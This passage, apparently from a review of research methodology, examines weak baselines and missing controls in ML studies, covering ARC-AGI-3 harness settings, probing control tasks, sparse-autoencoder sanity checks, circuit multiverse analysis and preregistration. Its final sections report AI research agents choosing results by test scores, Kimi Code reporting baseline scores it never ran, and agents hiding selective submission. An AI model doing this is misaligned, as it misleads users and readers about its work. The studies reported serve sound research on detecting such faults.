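In March, about six months before it published Astra's scores, ARC Prize committed to the like-for-like condition in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark. It said it would test all models on the official leaderboard with the same prompt, no added tools and no specially built harness. The second condition uses settings that OpenAI proposed in July, after a poor result for Sol but before anyone had published a result for Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated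 Sol's score of 7.8% and objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. With reasoning preserved and long histories condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's testing policy now includes both conditions, but it cites the Astra results, so it does not establish that ARC Prize had decided before the run to report the second condition.

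There are good reasons to report both scores. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with these settings turned on. ARC Prize wants to compare models without help designed for them. Its early tests showed how misleading such help can be, since a hand-built harness raised one model from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. This evidence counts less against OpenAI's two settings because they are not specific to any game. But a fair comparison under those settings would need Sol's score on the same private games as Astra's, and the 38.3% comes from the public ones.

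### Why a baseline is weak

The dates were public in the ARC-AGI-3 case, but for most weak baselines they are not. For example, one paper scored a baseline at 70% when a score of 76% had already been published. The researchers may have run the baseline in several ways and kept the lowest score, tuned their own method for a month and the baseline for an afternoon, or not known about the better score. The table would look the same in every case, as with papers A and B.

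Accidents are common enough to explain many weak baselines. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, note that researchers usually score the competing models themselves. The wording of a prompt, a limit on its length or an error in reading the answers can then unintentionally lower a rival's score. Gundersen and colleagues add that researchers often reuse the design of an earlier experiment, along with its weak baselines, so an auditor who counts papers can count one mistake many times. Ritzert's cut-off date also makes some allowance for researchers who didn't know about a better score because it came out after they finished their experiments but before their paper was published.

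An auditor cannot tell selection from carelessness by the direction of the errors, because both should produce too many low baseline scores. Most mistakes with a baseline, such as a bug or a badly chosen setting, make it worse, and researchers are least likely to look for those mistakes.

Ritzert found fewer understated baselines on datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard. This suggests that some researchers using other datasets had not known about better baseline scores, since a leaderboard makes such scores easy to find. But reviewers can find them just as easily, so the leaderboard may also have deterred researchers from deliberately choosing weak baselines.

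If a baseline was too weak to rule out a rival explanation for the paper's main result, that explanation is still possible, whatever made the baseline weak. The cause does matter for preventing the problem. A leaderboard helps researchers who did not know about a better score, but not those who tuned their baseline for only an afternoon. Preventing that requires equal, reported tuning budgets. If researchers ran several versions of the baseline and kept the weakest, an auditor could find out only from a record of all the runs or from a plan that specified the version in advance.

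## Interpretability findings retested with an added control

A stronger baseline usually reduces a method's lead. In interpretability research, where researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained network, an added control can change how a finding is interpreted. For example, a probe that seems to detect grammar in a network's activations may only be recognising words. Researchers can often add the missing control years later.

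### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a network's prediction. If the network labels a photo "dog", a plausible map outlines the dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers and generated the maps again. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the maps could still look plausible, although a network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs. A plausible map is therefore poor evidence that the network learned during training to base its prediction on the dog.

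However, the map of a random network may be accurate. If the network responds more strongly to the edges of the dog than to the lawn, a map that outlines the dog describes it correctly. Weight randomisation tests whether a finding depends on training, not whether it is true of the network. Researchers have repeatedly encountered this distinction when applying the control to newer methods.

### Random labels for every word

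A further problem is that probes are themselves trained. A large enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the words, so its accuracy may reflect its own learning more than the network's. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks, the fixed random labels described earlier. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar and context don't help, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Even a probe that memorised perfectly would have to guess for words that were not in the training text.

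Hewitt and Liang then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and a probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.3%. On random tags, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's 0.1-point lead on the real tags could easily come from its greater ability to memorise.

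The control task also reversed a comparison between ELMo's layers. In earlier studies, probes had tagged words more accurately from the first layer than from the second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear probe include both layers and an untrained network that receives ELMo's trained word vectors.

| What the linear probe reads | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
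|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Reading the second layer instead of the first lowers the probe's accuracy by 0.6 points on the real tags, but by 6.0 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the right tag. The reversal also appeared with the larger probe, but not when a simple probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In that test, selectivity was slightly higher on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

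The untrained network is also a control. On the real tags, the linear probe did only 0.3 points better with ELMo's second layer than with the untrained network, and the larger probe did 0.1 points worse. By this comparison, the second layer has learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context, but it is well ahead of the untrained network by selectivity. A researcher who had run both controls could have supported either conclusion by reporting only one of them.

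### Objections to control tasks

The strongest opposition to selectivity came from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which argues that a probe should estimate how much information the activations contain about the tags. A weak probe misses some of that information, so the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe available, even if it can also memorise random tags. The paper also questions penalising memorisation, since people have to memorise words to know a language.

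The researchers then show that the amount of information is a strange thing to measure. If a network never produces the same activations for two different sentences, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof does not depend on training, so it also applies to a random network that keeps sentences distinct. A trained network can only make the information easier to extract, and the researchers concede that they had no rigorous definition of "easier".

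Their own control replaces each activation vector with one that depends only on the word. If H is the uncertainty about a word's tag, measured in bits, the network's advantage over this control is

gain = H(tag, given the word's vector) − H(tag, given the activations).

For English, the uncertainty starts at 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits with a probe trained on vectors from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word from a large amount of text, and to 0.23 bits with a probe trained on BERT's activations. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the original uncertainty.

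The researchers ran the comparison in eleven languages, and BERT beat the fastText vectors in only five. They also tried vectors that started out random and were trained only with the probe, on the tagged text, and BERT beat those in all eleven. In Turkish, for example, the gain was −0.13 bits against fastText and 0.52 against the other vectors. Both controls remove context, so both are reasonable ways to measure what context adds. But the fastText vectors had already been trained on other text, which makes them much harder to beat. The negative gains also expose a problem with the measurement. A perfect probe could never extract less from the activations than from the word alone, but the real probes, trained on limited data, sometimes did.

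*Probing via Prompting* raised the other objection, that control-task accuracy falls when the probe reads a random network. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the same linear probe scores from 65.2% to 75.7% on random tags, and it scores highest on the untrained network, which had kept its trained word vectors. The two results are opposite, but either one shows that selectivity does not isolate the probe's ability to memorise.

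Researchers can also tune a probe to be selective. Hewitt and Liang shrank the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. They state that they picked such settings by hand for their selectivity. This is a sensible way to design a probe, but high selectivity is then partly a result of the search, so readers need to know about the search.

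### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In the 2020s, many interpretability researchers turned from probes to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features, out of tens of thousands available. A language model then reads text that activates a feature and writes a description of the feature, such as "words about deadlines". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict whether marked words in new text samples activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the SAE seems to have found a concept that the original network learned.

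*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network needs to have learned anything for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on it to score well on these metrics. It compares SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on three randomised versions of each model. The first version replaces each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. The second does the same but keeps the trained embeddings. The third uses the weights that Pythia's developers saved before training began.

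They also ran the trained models on meaningless input, replacing each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred. Descriptions should fail here because a word never has the same embedding twice, and they did, with scores close to chance for the largest model. But the scores for all three random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Measures of how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

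If Heap and colleagues had run only the noise-input control, the trained model would have passed easily, and the descriptions would have looked like evidence of learned concepts. The random networks suggest another source for much of the score, which is the text itself. Suppose that an activation vector x combines a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature is and each column of D is a feature's direction. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

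Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Most words are rare, so text has this sparse structure before a network processes it. An SAE could therefore recover features that random layers only passed along. The equation leaves out the non-linear steps in real networks. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random non-linear layers preserve the sparse structure and may make activations sparser, but they do not settle which effect explains the main result.

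The random networks did differ from the trained ones in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as the entropy −Σ p_w log p_w, where p_w is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word w. The entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single word and grows as the feature responds to more words. It increased in later layers of the trained models. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not increase, which is consistent with features that detect one or a few particular words.

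A wide spread alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the noise-input control also had a consistently wide spread. Its features responded to many unrelated words, and no description could fit them. Using both measures distinguishes the trained model from both controls, because the random networks matched it on descriptions but not on spread, and the noise-input control had a wide spread but failed on descriptions. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they tested only one family of models. They also say that SAEs may capture things in trained networks that they do not capture in random ones, and that the paper's result concerns what the usual average scores can establish.

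Some earlier comparisons had favoured the trained network. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Another study they cite found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way that words are. A researcher who had tested the control on a one-layer model or a chess model could reasonably have decided it was unnecessary.

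### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and stopped parts of the SAE from learning.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder stores a direction for each feature. The SAE rebuilds the activations as

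x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ... + z_m d_m + b,

where z_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is its direction, b is a constant, and all but a few of the z's are zero. Korznikov and colleagues compared a fully trained SAE with three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can learn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder again learns normally.
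- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that each feature responds to are random. The SAE still learns the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

According to the abstract, these controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The control scores do not all come from the same control. The full results for one type of SAE, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 model and averaged over three seeds, are less uniform.

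| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

None of the controls matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but was six points behind in probing. If Korznikov and colleagues had run only the frozen decoder, they would have reported that training raises the editing score from 0.55 to 0.72, whereas with only the soft-frozen decoder they would have reported that training makes no difference to editing.

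The interpretability score depends on the control in the same way. The soft-frozen decoder reached 0.87 or 0.88 (the abstract and main text differ), close to the trained SAE's 0.90. But the text that activates a feature depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen decoder has a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is a more direct test of whether an SAE must learn what its features respond to. The trained SAE clearly outperforms the frozen encoder, for which only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

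For probing, researchers find the feature whose activity best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and then train a classifier on that feature alone. The SAE has 73,728 features, so some will separate the reviews by chance. The frozen encoder, whose features are random, is a good control because it goes through the same search. Guessing scores 0.50, the frozen encoder scores 0.64, and the fully trained SAE scores 0.72. Random features can therefore produce more than half of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

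#### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

Much of the paper's case rests on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random that control is. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature of the network, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Turning 37 degrees towards the feature can raise that cosine to 0.6. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about which directions matter.

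Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any decoder direction having a cosine of at least 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is below 10^-315. This rules out close alignment but not partial alignment. They provide better evidence by tightening the limit on how far directions can move from their starting positions. When each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its start, it can reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a feature at right angles to that start. The tighter limit lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance therefore remains when the directions can barely move, though the editing score no longer matches the trained SAE's.

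#### What "match" means with three seeds

Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on a Llama model, with two types of SAE and two ways of drawing some of the random directions. The trained SAE was significantly better than the control in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. A test with only three seeds has little power, so the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAE and the control are equally good. One of the 21 significant probing results deserves little weight because the control scored exactly 0.500 with no variation between seeds and explained none of the variance, which suggests a failed run.

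Of the ten editing comparisons without a significant difference, six involve the soft-frozen decoder, which never did significantly worse than the trained SAE. The other four come from the later Gemma layer, where the test seems to be at fault. In this test, researchers swap some features of one city for those of another so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at the first and succeed at the second. At this layer, the trained SAE scored 0.51, barely better than no edit, so the controls, which scored 0.49 to 0.51, could hardly do much worse.

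#### A test with known features

The frozen controls are indirect, since nobody knows which features a real network uses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also ran a positive control on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features; one of these types found three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

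The result is strong evidence that an SAE can rebuild activations well without finding the features behind them. It does not show which SAEs to trust on a real network. TopK succeeded on the artificial data, but on Gemma's activations its frozen versions were still competitive with the trained one. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones.

### A test against random networks

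Neither SAE study set a general rule for how far a trained network must be ahead of random ones before a finding counts. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes one, which works for any method that produces a score:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on held-back text.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Build a set of null networks, which have the same architecture but lack whatever the finding is supposed to depend on. In the simplest case, all their weights are random.
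4. Apply the whole method again to each null network. For a probe, this means training a new probe each time.
5. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and turn the count into a p-value with the formula for repeated controls given earlier.

According to the appendix, false findings of this kind cannot pass the test when all the weights are random. That is slightly too strong, because about one random network in 20 would still pass at the 5% level, and testing every layer separately gives each network more chances to pass.

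BERT's sentiment probes failed this test at every layer. For parts of speech, the probes beat a simple guessing rule at all layers, but only those at the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and is still present after passing through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

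In the experiment on place names, the researchers trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from a small Pythia model's activations. The null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 standard deviations. If the researchers had compared the final layer only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings. If the null networks had also had random embeddings, the test could not have separated the contribution of the trained embeddings from that of the trained layers.

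#### The choice of null network

The appendix lists several other nulls, including partly trained networks, networks with one block of layers randomised, and activations rotated in a random direction. Each tests something different, and the researchers ask authors to report which they chose. Rotation is an extreme example of how much the choice can matter. It is a demanding control for a claim about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons together while preserving all the distances between activations. But it is useless for testing a linear probe, which can rotate its own weights to match. The probe's accuracy is then the same on every null as on the real network, so the p-value is always 1 and a critic could use this null to reject any linear probe.

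Seemingly technical details of a control can also change the result. In Heap and colleagues' study, randomised networks behaved more like the trained model when their weights had the same variance as the trained weights than when their weights were those saved before training, especially on a measure of how strongly features were active. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, changing how the random directions were drawn cut the frozen encoder's editing score from 0.64 to 0.40.

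Even a well-chosen null may not settle which explanation is right. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network with two internal parts, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either part is on. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. Either could easily beat the same explanation applied to random networks, and using more random networks would not help to separate them. Researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. If they force A on while the input is off, the output turns on, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B.

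### Selection by the retesters

The researchers who ran these retests knew the findings they were testing, and could have tried many controls and published only the most damaging. How much this matters depends on what they claim. Heap and colleagues argue that a high description score does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. One random network that reliably gets a high score is enough to establish this, no matter how many other controls they tried. The result must repeat across random draws, and the control must lack the property it is meant to lack, but other researchers can check both without knowing when the control was chosen.

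To show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, a critic would have to show that the trained SAE fails to beat suitable controls on every relevant measure, in tests sensitive enough to detect a lead. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and their data supports that narrower claim. Using the strongest control on each measure is fair for such a critique. But the abstract encourages the broader reading because it compares the trained SAE's score with the best score from several controls and calls the result a match.

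They chose the limit for the soft-frozen decoder after looking at data. While training an SAE, they noticed that it did most of its learning early, when its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points, so they set the limit at 0.8. For two of the controls, the main results also use whichever way of drawing random directions performed best. Both choices favour the critique, but the paper explains them and includes the scores for stricter limits and for the alternative draws, so readers can judge their effect. Heap and colleagues had less freedom of this kind with the random-weight control, because other researchers had been using versions of it for years, and they reported three versions.

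Outsiders can rerun a retest. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU for each SAE, so a sceptic could try a different limit or add seeds within days. A researcher could also commit to the controls before running a retest, as one registered study of explanation scoring did.

The retests cannot show what share of interpretability findings would fail with a better control. Researchers are more likely to retest findings they already doubt, and a retest that overturns a popular method attracts more attention than one that confirms it. The one-layer transformers and chess models, where training made a clear difference, appear in Heap and colleagues' paper only as related work.

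## Experiments that measure the effect of selection

A retest shows how much one added control changes a finding, but not how many other findings the original researchers could have reached with the same tools. Researchers can measure this by making the alternative choices themselves and counting how often the conclusion changes. In a multiverse analysis, they run every combination of a set of defensible choices and report the full spread of results. They can also imitate a researcher who wants a particular answer, or observe how an automated system chooses among its own results.

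### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a multiverse analysis of circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that researchers credit with one behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections, or edges, and the behaviour was completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

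To find a circuit, a researcher must choose how to score the edges, how to switch an edge off, which altered prompts to use, how to measure the effect, and where to set the threshold that determines the circuit's size. Mahale took the options for each choice from published work, added two prompt wordings and five random seeds, and fixed the grid in a dated plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

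A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). If N settings produce a circuit and n_c of them lead to statement c, the share of pairs of settings that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

F was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have gone much above 89%, so the settings disagreed nearly as often as they could. The two most common statements contradict each other. 41.1% of the circuits were distributed and mainly in early layers, while 28.5% were sparse and mainly in late layers. Ignoring sparsity, the circuit was mainly in early layers in 47.9% of settings and mainly in late layers in 43.6%. A researcher could therefore choose from about 3,600 settings that credit the early layers or about 3,300 that credit the late layers,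 all built from published options.

Fixing only one choice in advance would not have prevented this disagreement. The most influential choice was the metric, the measure of how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour, yet 59.4% of pairs of settings with the same metric still disagreed. Among pairs with the same seed, which only determined the sample of prompts, 73.1% disagreed. A plan that recorded the seed but left the metric open would have restricted the researcher very little.

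One objection is that different circuits might be different descriptions of the same mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits gave the right answer on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would have agreed almost as often. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so most pairs do not seem to be interchangeable.

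The 73.2% is the chance that two settings drawn at random from the grid disagree. Researchers who copy each other's default settings would probably disagree less often. The figure also depends on which settings produced a circuit. Nearly all of those with one metric did, compared with 22% of those with another, so 52% of the circuits came from the first metric. Mahale's paper is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. When it appeared, Mahale had registered a smaller replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it.

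#### The random control

Some disagreement would occur even if circuit discovery found nothing real, so the 73.2% disagreement rate needs a control. Mahale replaced every circuit with the same number of randomly chosen edges, turned these sets into statements with the same program, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random circuits disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, and the discovered circuits in 73.2%. The difference was too large to be chance. Taken at face value, it means that careful circuit discovery gives less stable answers than picking edges at random.

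The random circuits used as a control look stable because many of them are so large that the program's output for them cannot vary. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of the network, so the program always gives the same statement for it. About 45% of the settings produced circuits this large, and any two of their random counterparts agree automatically.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the order reversed. The real circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. Mahale concludes that real circuits are more stable than random ones once the comparison is fair, though still too unstable to serve as evidence in a regulatory filing. The results for individual sizes are more mixed.

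| Edges in the circuit | Settings | Real circuits, pairs that disagree | Random circuits, pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The real circuits are more stable up to 200 edges and less stable from 500 to 2,000. The averages of 27.5% and 42.3% give every pair the same weight, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of settings. Pairs of 10-edge circuits therefore make up 53% of the same-size pairs and account for almost the entire gap between the two averages. If each of the ten sizes counts equally instead, the real circuits disagree in 39% of pairs and the random ones in 36%, which reverses the order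 again.

All three comparisons use the same random circuits and the same number of edges. A plan that specified only "a size-matched random control" would have let a researcher report whichever average suited the argument. Mahale's plan specified the pooled comparison, which turned out to be the misleading one. Mahale ran the comparison within sizes later, and admits to having believed two mistaken readings of the data before then. The paper reports both comparisons, so a reader can see that the registered one was poor and that the later one corrected it. The table is more informative than any of the averages because it shows the sizes at which the control distinguishes a real circuit from a random one.

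### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, simulated a researcher who is trying to reach a particular answer, which Mahale's multiverse did not include. They studied cases where a language model labels the data and the researcher can change the prompt until the labels support the desired claim. Ordinary pre-registration offers weak protection here, because anyone can run an existing model in private before registering the plan. They therefore propose that researchers register the whole procedure, along with a rule for which models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

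The study measured false claims on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the true share is taken to be zero, and the simulated researcher succeeded if the model labelled at least 3% as AI-written. In the other, the model judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, and the researcher succeeded if the model chose it in at least 53% of them.

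Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, sampling settings, and whether the model saw one item at a time or ten. One prompt described the second day as a follow-up when people might have switched to healthier food. They ran all 11 on 14 existing models from four companies, and one model gave no usable output. By the scores they print, a single configuration produced the wanted false result in 15% of usable cases for the reviews and 24% for the diaries. A researcher free to try all 11 would have obtained it with 11 of the 13 usable models (85%) on each task, several times as often as one who had to commit to a single configuration.

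They registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model released afterwards was xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced a wanted result on the latest model before the registration, one for the reviews and six for the diaries. Only one of the seven did so again on Grok 4.20. Seven is a small number, but the comparison across all 20 models, each paired with the next one released, gave a similar result. Of the successes, 17 of the 23 on the reviews and 32 of the 44 on the diaries did not recur on the next model.

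With Grok 4.20, two other configurations produced the wanted result on the reviews, and two others did so on the diaries, so these failures do not show that the model was harder to manipulate. A researcher who had waited for the new model and then searched for a configuration would have succeeded on both tasks, while one who had committed to an earlier successful configuration would usually have failed. Four of the six later models gave the wanted result under at least one configuration. As Thomas and colleagues argue, the protection comes from committing to a configuration, and waiting for a newer model without doing so would give little protection.

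Many of the successes were probably luck. A model that chose at random in each pair of diaries would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, whereas the configurations succeeded 24% of the time across all models. Thomas and colleagues set this low bar to detect small shifts, and note that a conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%. Successes on the diaries carried over to the next model 27% of the time, hardly more than the overall rate, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. On the reviews, successes carried over 26% of the time, against an overall rate of 12%. Four of the six that carried over came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once, which suggests that several models share a real weakness with batches.

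The protocol does not seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in, for example, 70% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second run of the same model did. The wait for an eligible release was also modest, with a median of about ten days. However, a researcher could still register many configurations privately and report only the one that worked.

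For controls, the protocol would help most against lucky draws, such as a random direction that happened to have little effect on one model. It would help less against a weak baseline. For example, a classifier that sees only the words of a prompt doesn't use the model's activations, so a poor one chosen as the baseline for the harmfulness probe would score just as badly when the probe was tested on the next model.

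### Automated research systems

An automated research system uses language models to propose an idea, write and run the code, and draft the paper. Such a system may try many experiments before a person sees any of them, so its rule for choosing among them matters as much as a researcher's. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the rules used by two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

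The researchers collected 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set by reversing only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. Each system chose the best candidate from each version of each set ten times, for 200 choices per version. A system that ignored the test scores should have chosen the same candidates in both versions.

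| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-trained candidate in the original sets, but chose it about half the time when the test scores were reversed. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the best-trained candidate more often than any other. Both systems therefore used the test set to select results, as researchers do when they report the best of several test scores.

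The experiment shows that test scores affect the choice, but not how much this inflates the scores in finished papers. In ordinary use, test and validation scores will rarely rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, and where the two rankings agree, looking at the test set changes little. The systems also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The fault is easy to correct in principle, because the developers gave the component that selects candidates access to the test scores and could withhold them.

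Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose benchmarks, a step that comes before any results. They asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets, which were grouped into five levels of difficulty. Without further information, The AI Scientist v2 drew 18% of its choices from the easiest level, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. When the list included the best existing score for each dataset, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it chose any of those offered. A dated plan would have recorded that all these choices were made in advance, but it would not have improved them. A drug trial's protocol can likewise set a poor dose for the rival drug before anyone enrols.

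### Missing baselines in machine-written papers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three general-purpose agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) write 117 computer science papers. The instructions required at least two meaningful baselines, one of them strong or recent, tuned with the same effort as the new method. Each agent also had to write an experimental plan first and leave a note explaining any step it skipped.

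All three agents nevertheless tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when the related-work sections of their papers mentioned newer ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report a rate, so their observation does not show how common the problem is or whether people do better. But an agent that cites a newer method has at least come across it, which weakens one innocent explanation for weak baselines in human papers, that the researchers did not know about the stronger method.

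Zhang and colleagues found that in 28 of the 117 papers (24%), the experiments departed from the agent's own written plan or from the finished manuscript, for example because a planned baseline was missing from the code. The rate ranged from 18% for Claude Code to 33% for Kimi Code, which planned the most experiments. Kimi Code also reported scores for baselines it had never run. Since it planned more than it could complete, some of its missing baselines probably reflect a lack of time rather than a preference for favourable results. The 24% includes departures of all kinds, so it is not the share of papers with a dropped control.

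### Cheap reruns and unseen choices

The papers cost about $9 each. By the earlier arithmetic for repeated attempts, a researcher needs about 14 tries at a test with a 5% false-positive rate to have an even chance of a false success. Producing 14 complete papers would cost about $126. Rerunning a single control would usually cost much less.

When runs take little time and compute, an automated system, like a human researcher, can easily try several versions of a control and choose among them afterwards. The system may make that choice itself, discarding four versions of a baseline before its user sees the fifth. The user can then truthfully say that they saw only one. If the paper does not mention the other four, neither the user nor the reader knows that the system chose among them.

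*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of selection from another study, InnovationEval. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the investigator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

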